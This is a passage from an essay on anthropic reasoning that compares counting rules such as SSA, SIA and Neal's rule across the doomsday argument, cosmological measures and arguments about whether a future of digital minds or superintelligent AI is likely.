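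*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) gives a stronger version of the objection. Suppose you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is. Processes in your body determined when you woke, so you can use evidence about sleep to judge which times are likely. Now suppose someone has made an exact duplicate of you, and you don't know whether you are the original. There are physical facts about both people, but no physical process placed "you" in one of them. Adlam calls this pure self-locating uncertainty and argues that in such cases any consistent set of probabilities is equally rational.

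Defenders of indifference often appeal to bets. Azhar and colleagues cite Alexander Vilenkin's example of a conference where 80% of the guests are wearing white hats and 20% black, and each must bet on the colour of their own hat without seeing it. If everyone bets on white, 80% win. Adlam replies that such arguments assume that you want to maximise the group's total winnings. She considers five copies of one person, who receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Over the next year, each gets food in proportion to her number, so the copies end up with very different weights. All five then bet on their own number. If they care equally about every copy, they should all bet on 1, which wins for two of them. But if they care about each copy in proportion to her weight, they should bet on 10. In Adlam's view, the probability you give to being copy i only expresses how much you care about that copy:

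p_i = c_i ÷ (sum of all the c's),

where c_i is the weight you give to copy i's winnings.

Adlam objects to the suggestion that reason requires us to treat the copies equally for some purpose other than winning bets, because an instruction to treat possibilities equally has no content until we decide how to divide them up. If you drop a needle on a wooden floor, the chance that it crosses a crack depends on whether you treat all angles or all vertical distances as equally likely. We can find out which is right from how people actually drop needles. With copies, there is no such process to settle whether each person or each kilogram of person should get equal probability.

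Adlam is right that the success of bets can't prove indifference. The 99.77% figure for the clones comes from counting every clone equally, which is the point in dispute. But giving up indifference makes theories much harder to test. In 2010, Srednicki and Hartle proposed testing a theory together with assumed probabilities for where in the universe we are. Azhar and colleagues object that this could rescue almost any theory. If a very large universe contains one place where people measure a background temperature of 5 degrees, we could make that the theory's prediction by assuming that we live there. Adlam accepts a similar consequence and concludes that some ways of testing multiverse theories may not be legitimate.

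Adlam's argument is strongest when observers have identical experiences, as some simulated people might. It applies less directly to people born in different centuries, whose experiences differ. But Adlam notes that when observers are distinguishable, you can ask what your own experiences tell you about your situation without counting anyone else, so it is unclear why the number of observers should matter.

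### Biased alternatives

Another option is to keep a general rule but give some observers less weight. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues examine a bias against massively deceived observers, such as Boltzmann brains, in a 2026 draft, *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*. They argue that most replies to scepticism justify trusting your own experience but not assuming that everyone else's is reliable. Under indifference you can't separate the two, because if you accept a theory on which most observers with your evidence are deceived, you must think that you are probably deceived as well.

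They apply the bias through a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.1, and two worlds are equally likely. One contains two deceived observers and the other contains one who is not deceived. In a biased version of SIA, each deceived observer counts for 0.1, so the first world gets a weight of 0.2 and the second gets a weight of 1. This makes you 5/6 confident that you live in the second world, whereas ordinary SIA would make you 2/3 confident that you live in the first.

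The bias also produces odd credences about ordinary chance events. Suppose a person lives in a green room on Monday and then dies, after which someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, a second person is born on Tuesday in a white room that looks green under green light. On tails, the second person's room really is green. With a discount factor of 0.1, a biased version of SSA gives a person who knows it is Monday a credence of 20/31 in heads, even though nobody has tossed the coin yet. The biased version of SIA avoids this problem by giving 1/2.

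But both versions have trouble with a simpler case. You are in a room with your eyes closed, facing a wall that is almost certainly red, though there is a tiny chance that it is white and trick lighting makes it look red. You know you will see red when you open your eyes. Trick lighting would deceive you only once your eyes are open, so the bias makes you more confident that the lighting is normal as soon as you open them, even though you knew exactly what you would see.

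Dogramaci and colleagues don't choose between indifference and bias, and they can't find a definition of "deceived" that excludes Boltzmann brains without causing such problems. It would be circular to count people as deceived if the beliefs that are rational for them are badly wrong, because the bias is supposed to help determine which beliefs are rational. Anyone who discounts simulated people or digital minds needs a similar definition, and a reason for discounting them other than dislike of the result.

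### What carries over to finite populations

In a finite population, the share of observers of a given kind doesn't depend on the order in which you count them, so the problem that led cosmologists to use cutoffs doesn't arise for a human species that will one day die out. But you still have to choose whom to count, what units to count in, and whether to give extra weight to hypotheses with more observers.

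Azhar and colleagues repeat an example from Garriga and Vilenkin that shows why the reference class matters. A universe contains equal numbers of large and small civilizations, and nobody knows the size of their own. Each civilization has exactly one astronomer, so an astronomer should give a probability of 1/2 to living in a large one. If large civilizations have a million people and small ones a thousand, an ordinary citizen should be about 99.9% confident of living in a large one, and the astronomer is still right to say 1/2.

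The unit we count in matters just as much. Suppose history contains 100 billion biological people who each live 50 years, and 100 billion digital minds that each run for one year at a thousand times the speed of a brain. Biological people then account for half of the lives, 98% of the calendar years lived and about 5% of the years experienced. Dorr and Arntzenius leave open whether to measure observer-time physically or psychologically, and Azhar and colleagues leave open whether longer-lasting subjective states should count for more.

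| Choice in cosmology | Matching choice in arguments about AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Where to put the cutoff | How far into the future to count minds | A finite history has an end, so everyone can be included |
| Which clock defines the cutoff | Whether to count lives, calendar years or observer-moments | In a finite population, every unit gives a definite total |
| Whether to sample each kind of pocket universe equally | Whether to weight civilizations or individuals equally | A pocket universe can contain infinitely many observers |
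| Whether to count only what can send a signal to one path | Whether to count only minds with our evidence | Physics determines which signals arrive, but no physical boundary determines a reference class |
| Whether Boltzmann brains count as observers | Whether digital minds count as observers | A theory dominated by Boltzmann brains undermines its own evidence, but a future full of digital minds need not |

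The match also fails for all of these choices because the youngness paradox compares young and old universes that all exist, while arguments about AI usually compare possible futures, only one of which will happen. Counting the minds in each future is then not enough, because you also need to decide whether your existence is evidence for the more populous future. The answer in the incubator depends on the same decision, which a cosmological measure doesn't settle.

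The definition of an observer also matters more in arguments about AI than in physics. Dorr and Arntzenius find that it makes no real difference to any comparison of theories in physics so far. For example, a theory with too many Boltzmann brains fails even if we count only those with bodies. But hypotheses about AI often differ mainly in how many digital minds they predict, and it is unclear whether digital minds count as observers. Dorr and Arntzenius also show that, once you have reasonable starting credences, you can respond to new evidence without defining an observer. This doesn't help much with arguments about AI, because they mostly rely on things we have always known about ourselves.

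Rules for finite populations are harder to test, too. Cosmologists can check a measure against the background temperature and several constants of nature, but a rule for counting humans and digital minds mainly makes predictions about the future. The factors involved are also much smaller. If one possible future contains a trillion times as many minds as another, SSA can favour the smaller future by a factor of about a trillion. Strong evidence of other kinds could outweigh that, but no realistic evidence could outweigh the factor of exp(10³⁷) in the youngness paradox.

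How close the analogy is also depends on what a measure is. In a passage that Dorr and Arntzenius quote, Tegmark writes that there is a correct measure "that nature subscribes to" and that physicists need to find it. If so, a measure is very different from a reference class, since few people think nature has a preferred class of humans. Dorr and Arntzenius see no need for such extra facts about nature. They regard a measure as part of a reasonable person's starting credences, favoured for its simplicity. On their view, choosing a measure is much the same kind of decision as choosing a reference class.

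The finite rules also don't help to choose a measure for an infinite universe. Azhar and colleagues set the measure problem aside and consider only universes with a finite volume of spacetime, though they expect their principle to apply to infinite ones once physicists have adopted a measure. Dogramaci and colleagues also leave out infinite populations. But an infinite universe may contain infinitely many civilizations at our stage and infinitely many at every later one, in which case an argument about AI whose reference class includes all observers needs a measure. Counting only people and machines descended from life on Earth keeps the total finite, but that is a choice of reference class, and the incubator with 9,900 outsiders shows how much such a choice can change the answer.

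## The doomsday argument under different counting rules

The doomsday argument is that humanity's future is likely to be short, given our place in the order of human births. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom reports that the physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but didn't publish it, that the philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print in 1989, and that the physicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993. The argument's conclusion depends on the reference class and the unit of counting.

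### Gott's interval and Leslie's update

Gott's version uses only how long something has lasted so far. If you come across it at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of its life. At the start of that stretch, 1/40 of its life has passed and 39/40 remains. At the end, the proportions are reversed. So you can be 95% confident that it will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it already has. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. It fell 20 years later, which is within even the narrower 50% interval of about 3 to 24 more years.

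Gott warns that the method fails if the observer has a special reason to be there at that time. A wedding guest can't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come to see the beginning. For humanity, the method has to count births instead of years, because the population has grown and most people so far have lived late in human history to date. With about 60 billion births up to now, the 95% interval for future births is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion.

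Bostrom considers this version incorrect. It doesn't account for specific dangers, so it would give the same interval even if an asteroid were due to hit Earth next week.

Leslie's version, which he credits to Carter, starts with those dangers. You first judge how likely various totals are, using evidence about asteroids, wars and so on. Then you take your birth rank k into account. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all humans as the reference class, you could equally well have had any rank from 1 to N, where N is the number of humans who will ever live. Therefore

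P(your rank is k | N) = 1/N if N is at least k, and 0 otherwise.

You multiply the prior probability of each total N by 1/N and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the prior is itself proportional to 1/N, you get Gott's interval. For a birth rank of k, the probability that the total exceeds x is then k/x, which leaves a 2.5% chance of a total above 40k. Gott's formula therefore contains a prior that isn't based on any evidence about humanity.

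### A worked example

Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that the evidence about dangers gives the smaller total a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Your birth rank of about 60 billion is possible under either total, but it is 1,000 times as probable under the smaller one. That raises the odds to 1,000 to 99, and the probability of the smaller total to about 91%.

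Even the smaller total leaves room for 140 billion more births, which would take about a thousand years at roughly today's rate of 130 million a year.

People who study AI often give much higher starting probabilities for a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity or do comparable harm. They range from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. The forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points. If we multiply the odds by 1,000, as in the example, 5% becomes 98% and 50% becomes 99.9%, so most of these estimates would end up close together.

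The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels the shift. It multiplies the prior of each total by N, so before you consider your rank, the odds of the smaller total in the example fall from 1:99 to 1:99,000. Your rank then multiplies those odds by 1,000, which brings them back to 1:99, so the smaller total keeps its probability of 1%.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gets the same answer more directly. His rule takes into account your memories, including your knowledge of your birth rank. Only one person can have that rank, and that person exists under either total number of people. The chance that they also have the rest of your memories is the same either way, so your memories don't favour either total.

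The full indexical conditioning of Brewer and colleagues restores the 1/N, because it includes the chance that you are the person selected:

ε × 1/N,

where ε is the tiny probability that the person at rank k has all your other characteristics. Population size cancels when their rule considers existence alone, but not here, because only one person can have your rank. If you leave your rank out at first, a factor of N appears, but learning the rank then adds a second 1/N and the result is the same. Brewer and colleagues describe the effect as a mild reduction in the probability of very large totals, but in this example it raises 1% to 91%.

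### Changing the unit and the class

Counting observer-moments instead of people changes nothing if every life contains equally many. But if people in the longer future live ten times as long as people have so far, the larger total contains about 10,000 times as many moments as the smaller one, and the probability of the smaller total rises to 99%. A forum post, *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, likewise says that counting observations makes the argument "much sharper". Shorter future lives would weaken the argument.

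Counting observer-moments can also remove the effect. If we restrict the reference class to moments that share your knowledge of your birth rank, as Bostrom did for the incubator, every moment in it belongs to someone with an early rank under both totals, and the probability stays at 1%. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument fails.

Brewer and colleagues consider widening the class from *Homo sapiens* to the genus *Homo*, which includes extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals. The likelihood is then 1 divided by the total membership of the genus. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 billion members of other *Homo* species once lived. The two totals become 300 billion and 200.1 trillion, their ratio falls from 1,000 to 667, and the probability of the smaller total falls from 91% to 87%.

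If the reference class includes all minds, the result depends on how many exist outside humanity. If there are 10¹⁷ of them whatever happens to us, a further 200 trillion humans would increase the class by only 0.2%. Your birth rank would then be almost no evidence of how many humans will ever live.

| Counting rule | Probability of the smaller total |
|---|---|
| Prior, from evidence about dangers | 1% |
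| SSA, all humans | 91% |
| SSA with SIA | 1% |
| Neal's rule | 1% |
| Full indexical conditioning, all humans | 91% |
| SSA, observer-moments, future lives ten times as long | 99% |
| SSA, only observer-moments that know their birth rank | 1% |
| SSA, genus *Homo*, with 100 billion earlier members | 87% |
| SSA, all minds, with 10¹⁷ elsewhere | Just over 1% |

Neal regards this dependence as the main reason to reject the argument. He imagines archaeologists discovering that an extra 100 billion people once lived in China, which would raise everyone's birth rank and, under the argument, could double the odds that humanity will colonise the galaxy. He also asks whether descendants with computers implanted in their brains would count as human. If they didn't, and only they could colonise the galaxy, the argument would no longer count against colonisation. Neal thinks it ridiculous that a decision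 about whom to call human should affect our beliefs about what will happen.

He also finds that the argument reverses if we count intellectual communities instead of individuals. There were many such communities in the past, but modern communications have joined them into one. If civilization collapses without killing everyone, there will be many again, whereas a civilization able to colonise the galaxy would probably stay in contact. Our belonging to a single worldwide community would then be evidence for colonisation.

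Brewer and colleagues reply that choosing a different class means asking a different question. You can run one doomsday argument for *Homo sapiens* and another for *Homo*, and a broader class gives a higher birth rank and a more optimistic forecast for that class. But mammals may have a long future even if humans don't. And in the example, the question is always how many humans there will be, yet changing the class changes the probability from 91% to 87% or almost to 1%.

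### What each answer costs

Neal also applies the argument to cases where it seems plainly wrong. Suppose an asteroid will certainly kill everyone, and you live alone on the island of South Georgia, on the opposite side of the Earth from the impact, so you will probably be the last human to die. The argument implies that you should suspect far fewer people have ever lived than historians believe. Or suppose you live in a village of 100 people, the highest in the world, and can't tell whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. The argument implies that your "altitude rank" should make you favour the smaller figure by a factor of 1,000.

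Brewer and colleagues accept the first kind of inference. They say the last survivor of a calamity would be right to lower the probability of a large past population, but would have so much other evidence about the past that the effect would hardly matter. This reply is reasonable for the asteroid, but it helps less with the future, where the doomsday argument is powerful because other evidence is lacking.

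SIA avoids these inferences, but it leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem, in which a philosopher settles questions in physics by counting the observers each theory predicts. In Neal's version, one theory predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten, and the evidence so far favours neither. Under SIA, the philosopher prefers the first theory by a trillion to one. Almost no experiment could change the philosopher's mind, since the chance that the experimenters made a mistake or committed fraud is always far greater than one in a trillion.

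Neal's own rule leads to a similar conclusion. Brewer and colleagues show this with Alice, their prisoner, who knows nothing about astronomy either. She doesn't know how often life arises on a suitable planet, and starts by treating each power of ten, down to some very small limit, as equally likely. Under Neal's rule, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. Under full indexical conditioning, she learns only that life can't be so rare that no observers would be expected anywhere.

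Neal accepts part of this. He thinks that if two theories agree on the size of the universe, we should favour the one in which intelligent species are more densely spread, but that we can draw no clear conclusion if the theories disagree on size. He is also somewhat pessimistic about humanity's future, because we haven't seen any aliens, not because of our birth rank.

SSA has a presumptuous philosopher problem too. Suppose two theories agree about everyone who has lived so far, but one predicts a trillion times as many people in all. A philosopher who accepts SSA could tell physicists that the theory with fewer people is a trillion times more likely, and that they needn't run a test. This is the doomsday argument with different numbers. SIA therefore isn't the only rule under which the number of observers can outweigh experimental evidence. But anyone who uses SIA to avoid the doomsday argument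 has to accept a strong conclusion about the number of observers in the universe.

### Extinction as a matter of chance

Another response to the doomsday argument appeals to objective chance. In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) considers a case in which humanity has a known 1/2 chance of dying out after 100 billion people, and otherwise reaches 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth human. According to the doomsday argument, you should be almost certain of early extinction, but Thomas says your credence should be 1/2.

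The philosopher David Lewis held that your credence in an outcome should ordinarily match its known chance. If you know that a coin is fair, you should be 50% confident of heads. Thomas argues that this applies once your evidence fully locates you, meaning that it picks out one person at one time in each world that might be real. "I am the 70 billionth human" does this, but "I am human" doesn't, because it fits a million times as many people if extinction comes late. So your credence in late extinction should match its chance after you learn your rank. Before that, you should be about a million times more confident of late extinction than of early extinction. Thomas doesn't find this troubling, since nobody is ever that ignorant of who they are.

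The principle of self-locating indifference proposed by Azhar and colleagues gives the same result when extinction is a matter of chance within one theory. They leave the doomsday argument to future research, so what follows is a derivation from their formula and not a result they state. Let a single theory give the worked example's smaller total a chance of 1% and the larger total a chance of 99%. Besides its chance, only the number of moments in your subjective state affects an outcome's weight. Future people don't share your memories of the 21st century, however many there are, so this number is the same in both cases. If we call it n, the probability of the smaller total is

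0.01n ÷ (0.01n + 0.99n) = 1%.

If the two totals come from rival theories instead, the answer depends on whether you were ever ignorant of your rank. People in the incubator start out not knowing their cell number, so learning it is new evidence. But when you first read an estimate of your birth rank, you already remember living in modern times. The same number of people have those memories under both theories, so the estimate favours neither. The rule gives 91% only if you imagine not knowing which century you live in.

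Thomas's approach also has limits. Rival scientific theories don't have known chances, and Thomas concedes that the doomsday argument may work for someone whose prior describes complete ignorance of who they are. Duplicates are another difficulty. Suppose late extinction would mean a million distant groups of people, each an exact copy of the 100 billion who would exist under early extinction. No ordinary evidence could tell you which group you were in, and Thomas accepts that you should then be extremely confident of late extinction, which makes the approach as presumptuous as SIA in this case.

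An AI catastrophe may not be a matter of chance in Thomas's sense. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people base their estimates partly on how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard it is to align (to make it pursue the goals its designers intend), and how well institutions can govern it. The difficulty of alignment seems more like an unknown fact than a coin toss. But everyone who makes these estimates already knows roughly when they live. Thomas suggests that judgements of likelihood usually take such knowledge for granted, in which case there is no further update to make. A supporter of SSA can reply that the estimates draw on evidence about AI and ignore birth rank, so forecasters still have to update on it. That update needs a prior for someone who doesn't know when they live, and it is hard to see why a forecaster's 1% or 5% should be that prior.

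### If there are many civilizations

The argument changes again if many civilizations exist. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, assume that some civilizations die out early and others grow enormous, and that each of us is a random person from all of them combined. We are more likely to belong to a given large civilization than to a given small one, because the large one has more people, but we are less likely to have an early birth rank there, by the same factor. These effects cancel, so if a tenth of all civilizations become large, ours has a one in ten chance of doing so.

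We don't know that fraction, though, and an early birth rank is evidence that it is low. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, work out how strong this evidence is. Let f be the fraction of civilizations that become large, and let R be the number of people in a large civilization divided by the number in a small one. Every civilization has the same number of people with early ranks, but a higher f means more people in total. The probability that a random person has an early rank is

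P(early rank | f) = 1 ÷ (1 + f(R − 1)).

If every value of f from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, our own chance of becoming large is then

1/ln R − 1/(R − 1).

This chance was 1/2 before the update. It falls to about 14% with R = 1,000, as in the worked example, and to 7% with R equal to a million. The ordinary argument would reduce it to about one in a thousand in the first case and one in a million in the second. The universal version is milder because it doesn't strongly rule out moderate values of f, under which our chances are still good.

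The result depends heavily on the prior. If civilizations face three independent threats, and every survival rate is equally likely for each threat, the chance of becoming large starts at one in eight. It falls to about one in 1,500 when R is a billion. Gerig and colleagues also consider an unknown number of threats, where half of all civilizations survive each one. They compare two priors that start with nearly the same overall chance of survival but differ in how quickly the probability falls as the number of threats rises. Our resulting chance is about 2% under one prior and about four in a million under the other.

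Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, argues that we should update our beliefs in different theories about the frequencies, rather than update the frequencies directly as Knobe and colleagues do. If the only theories are that all civilizations die early and that none do, the ordinary doomsday argument returns in full, because other civilizations would share our fate under either theory.

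The universal version gives us reason to worry more about dangers that threaten civilizations in general, but not about dangers specific to us. In an example from Knobe and colleagues, the orbit of one asteroid threatens only us, so the argument gives no reason to think it more dangerous. But if solar systems generally form with more asteroids than we thought, that threatens civilizations everywhere, and the argument does give reason to think it more likely. By the same reasoning, the argument would raise the probability that civilizations which build advanced AI usually lose control of it and die out, but not the probability of a catastrophe caused by one company's careless mistake.

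The doomsday argument doesn't show that AI is the danger, however. Like the predicted end of time, it implies a hazard without identifying a cause. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004), Olum objects that for most people to live in small civilizations, perhaps only one civilization in a billion could become large. Civilizations might stay small because of wars, natural disasters or a choice not to grow, but he finds it hard to imagine these stopping nearly all of them from growing. The doomsday argument gives no reason why they would.

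SIA cancels the universal argument as well, and Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to accept SIA. They also assume either that the universe is finite or that someone has solved the measure problem, since otherwise f is undefined. The proper-time cutoff, which cosmologists have ruled out, would remove the argument. It weights early observers so heavily that nearly everyone would have an early birth rank even if every civilization became large, so our own rank would be no evidence about f. The argument survives under the scale-factor cutoff because the bias towards early observers is negligible over a million years, during which space grows by only about 0.02% in volume.

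### What counts as doom

These calculations all concern the total number of observers in a class. A small total could mean that humanity soon becomes extinct, but humanity could also survive for a long time with a small population. At a million births a year, the 140 billion births left in the example would last 140,000 years. The total could also be small because humans have successors who fall outside the class.

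*The AI Risk Spectrum* says that "doom" in discussions of AI risk generally includes extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization. The doomsday argument concerns only the total number of people who will ever live, which could still be large after some of these outcomes. Humans who had permanently lost control to AI might still have hundreds of trillions of descendants, and civilization might recover from a collapse. In other cases, the total depends on whether digital minds count as people.

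| Outcome | Total if only biological humans count | Total if digital minds count too |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and no minds remain | Small | Small |
| AI kills everyone and conscious AIs spread through the galaxy | Small | Large |
| AI takes control, but a large human population continues | Large | Large |
| AI takes control and keeps the human population small | Small | Depends on the number of digital minds |
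| Civilization collapses and later recovers | Probably large | Probably large |
| Humans willingly give way to digital successors | Small | Large |

If the reference class contains only humans, the argument therefore makes some AI catastrophes more likely, but it makes a peaceful handover more likely by the same factor. Suppose the 1% prior for the smaller total is split evenly between extinction caused by AI and a future in which people willingly become digital. The update raises each from 0.5% to about 45%. If digital minds also count, the handover and a catastrophe in which conscious AIs replace us both belong with the large totals, so the argument makes them less likely.

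## Whether our being biological is evidence against a digital future

If digital minds count as observers, the fact that we are biological seems to be evidence against a future digital transition, a change after which most minds run on computers instead of in biological brains. Computers could run far more minds than biology has ever produced, so if a transition lies ahead, a random mind from the whole of history would almost certainly be digital. It would then be extremely unlikely for us to be biological. Since we are, according to this argument, there probably won't be a transition.

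The premise that artificial observers outnumber biological ones is plausible. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if civilizations commonly build machine intelligences that outlast them or spread into new places, a random observer in a large universe may well be artificial. The dispute is over whether people who already know they are biological can infer anything from this.

### A worked example

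Suppose that if there is no transition to digital minds, 10¹² minds will ever exist, all of them human, and that if there is one, 10²⁰ will, nearly all of them digital. In both cases, 10¹¹ humans live before the date when the transition happens or would have happened, and you are one of them.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all minds in the reference class, your chance of being one of these early humans is 10¹¹/10¹², or one in ten, if there is no transition, and 10¹¹/10²⁰, or one in a billion, if there is one. Being an early human therefore favours a future without a transition by 10⁸ to 1. Even if you started out 99.9% sure of a transition, you would end up giving it a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

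This combines two facts about you, that you are biological and that you live early, which can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a transition would also end biological humanity. Being biological then counts against a transition by a factor of 10⁹. But given that you are biological, living before the date favours a transition by a factor of ten, because all biological humans would live before the date if there were a transition, and only a tenth would if there were not.

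The combined factor is 10²⁰/10¹², the ratio of the two totals, because the number of early humans cancels. It does not depend on any difference between brains and computers. Neal points out that birth rank matters in the doomsday argument only because it identifies a group that you know you belong to and whose size you know, so any other such group would work as well. One of Neal's examples is the roughly one billion people born between the invention of nuclear weapons and the first visit to the moon. Anyone in that group could derive the same factor of 10⁸ against a transition, and against a future with 10²⁰ biological descendants.

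The argument also doesn't require the other minds to come later. Neal uses it to get a factor of 10,000 against intelligent life on Jupiter, assuming at most 10¹² humans and, if Jovians exist, 10¹⁶ of them.

Other counting rules give very different factors for the same two futures.

| Counting rule | Factor against a transition |
|---|---|
| SSA, all minds | 10⁸ |
| SSA, only humans before the possible date | 1 |
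| SSA with SIA, all minds | 1 |
| Neal's rule | 1 |
| SSA, all minds weighted by subjective time | 10¹¹ |

If the reference class includes only humans who live before the possible transition date, everyone in it lives early whatever happens later, so living early is no evidence against a transition. The self-indication assumption (SIA) and Neal's rule both cancel the effect, as they do in the doomsday argument. In the last row, each digital mind is assumed to run for as long as a human life but a thousand times as fast, so the future with a transition contains a thousand times as much experience and the factor grows accordingly.

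### Pereira's argument

The most detailed version of the argument is Pereira's *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Pereira begins by noting that humans are a tiny minority of the probably conscious beings on Earth, even if we count only mammals. If we should expect to be typical conscious beings, that expectation has already failed.

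Pereira's solution is to give larger minds more weight. Pereira proposes that we reason as if our present observer-moment were a random one, with each moment weighted by its size in "consciousness-space-time". Pereira compares this to saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans. A creature with almost no consciousness also gets almost no weight, whereas ordinary counting would give it the same weight as a person.

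No one can yet measure the size of a mind. Pereira suggests using Φ, a quantity from integrated information theory that assigns each system a degree of consciousness. He acknowledges that it is an open question whether human minds are large enough to make up for being so outnumbered.

The argument then turns to "AI++", David Chalmers's term for an AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Pereira sets it out in three premises:

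1. If we create one AI++, we or other AI++s will create many.
2. If there are many AI++s, they will dominate consciousness-space-time.
3. Under the weighted rule, AI++s probably do not dominate consciousness-space-time.

Therefore, we will probably not create AI++.

The first premise could fail if there were only ever one AI++. Pereira replies that a single system that kept growing would dominate anyway because of its size. The choice of weighting matters most in this case. Suppose the transition in the worked example produced one vast mind and no more humans. If we count minds equally, nearly everyone who ever lived would be an early human, so our being early humans would favour a transition by ten to one. If we weight by size, and the vast mind is as large as 10²⁰ human lives, the same fact counts against a transition by 10⁸ to 1.

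The first premise could also fail if future computers mostly ran simulations of people like us. Pereira answers that a computer can't perform more operations by running a simulation, so simulated people would compete with superintelligent systems for the same resources. A simulation that left out most of its inhabitants' surroundings could still contain more minds than the world that runs it, but Pereira sees no reason to think we live in one.

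The second premise requires AI++ to be conscious. Pereira considers John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions for handling the symbols. Searle concludes that a digital computer, which also only handles symbols, understands nothing. Pereira replies that individual neurons understand nothing either, yet brains are conscious. Searle accepts that the brain is a kind of machine, so even if his argument is right, people might build a conscious AI that works more like a brain.

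The third premise is the hardest to defend. To justify counting people who don't exist yet, Pereira borrows an example from John Leslie. Three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you live in, you should bet on the later one, even though its people may not exist yet. This is convincing, but Leslie's example specifies that both groups will exist, while Pereira has to infer from our own position whether the later group will exist at all. SSA and SIA disagree about that inference, and Leslie's example doesn't help resolve it.

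### What the animals show

Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, responds to the problem with animals in another way, starting from the same fact as Pereira and concluding that most animals are not conscious.

Standish first has to deal with an embarrassing parallel. Standish lives in Australia, which has about a fiftieth of China's population, but it would be absurd to infer that Chinese people aren't conscious. There are many more small countries than large ones, so living in a country of Australia's size isn't surprising. To avoid depending on how we divide animals into groups, Standish uses body mass. Smaller species have denser populations, and there are more of them. Standish estimates from this that if all animals are conscious, the chance that a random one weighs more than m is

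P(heavier than m) = (m ÷ m₀)^(−1/2),

where m₀ is the mass of the lightest conscious animal. If that is a worm weighing a millionth of a gram, the chance of weighing more than 10 kg is about 1 in 100,000. Standish is therefore 99.7% confident that not all animals are conscious, and 99% confident even if we leave out everything smaller than an ant. For mammals alone the figure is about 90%, which Standish considers too weak to support a conclusion.

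Standish adds that one can read the result as being about which animals belong in the reference class, not about consciousness. We can therefore respond to the same fact by giving small minds little weight, denying that they are conscious, or excluding them from the class. Counting animals doesn't favour any of these responses. On Standish's figures, animals heavier than 10 kg would together carry as much weight as smaller ones only if each counted for about 100,000 times as much as an average smaller animal, and nobody has measured whether they should.

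Pereira's argument needs the first response, because the weighting that makes humans more typical than mice would also make superintelligent AI more typical than humans. If small animals aren't conscious, there is no case for the weighting, though one could still argue against a digital future by counting minds equally. In any case, Pereira identifies no particular obstacle to superintelligent AI and suggests only that "there might be such an obstacle".

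### Why we don't live in a galactic civilization

*Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* finds that typicality conflicts with observation even among observers who exist now, so the conflict doesn't depend on AI or on the future. If inflation has made the universe infinite, it contains some civilizations billions of years older than ours, and some of these have probably filled their galaxies. Our galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars. If 1% have habitable planets, and each planet supports 10¹⁰ people, as Earth roughly does, a civilization that fills the galaxy has 10¹⁹ members. Suppose only a tenth of present civilizations are that large, and the rest are like ours. Then only about one observer in 100 million lives in a small civilization, as we do.

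Gott would keep the anthropic rule and change our expectations about the future. Bostrom reports in the chapter *The Doomsday Argument* that Gott put our chance of colonizing the galaxy at about one in a billion, because colonization would mean at least a billion times more people in the future than in the past.

Olum is less sure what to give up, and considers several possibilities. One is to count civilizations instead of individuals, so that being in a small one would be unsurprising. But if you received a letter inviting you to join an experiment with equal numbers of groups of 10 people and groups of 1,000, you should expect to be in a large group, and talking it over with the other members wouldn't change that.

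Advanced beings may also be so different from us that they don't belong in our reference class. Digital minds are an obvious example, but Olum gives a reason why excluding such beings may not be enough. Some civilizations might spread across their galaxies without changing so much, and they would contain most of the observers in the class even if they were only a millionth of all civilizations. So excluding digital minds removes the conflict only if practically no civilization spreads in biological form. Olum's best guess is that many obstacles act together. If only one civilization in ten gets past each of nine obstacles, such as nuclear war, the dangers of nanotechnology or a decision to stay at home, only one in a billion becomes large. Olum calls even this explanation "somewhat of a stretch".

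Ćirković, in *Too Early?*, replies that few civilizations have become large so far. The universe used to be more hostile to life, partly because explosions called gamma-ray bursts, which can sterilize much of a galaxy, were more frequent. Ćirković models the chance that a civilization has become large by time t as

p(t) = p₀ × (1 − exp(−t/τ)),

where p₀ is the eventual chance and τ is the time over which the hostility fades.

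The formula can remove the conflict, but only if τ is enormous. With Olum's populations, p(t) must be about one in a billion for even half of all observers to live in small civilizations. If p₀ is a tenth, τ must be about 100 million times the age of the galaxies, far longer than the timescale of any change Ćirković describes. Ćirković also considers a series of separate steps, and eight steps that each take ten times the age of the galaxies would be enough. But this reply works only if we count just the observers who exist now. Ćirković accepts that the problem will return in the distant future, and the argument against a digital transition already includes the minds that will live then.

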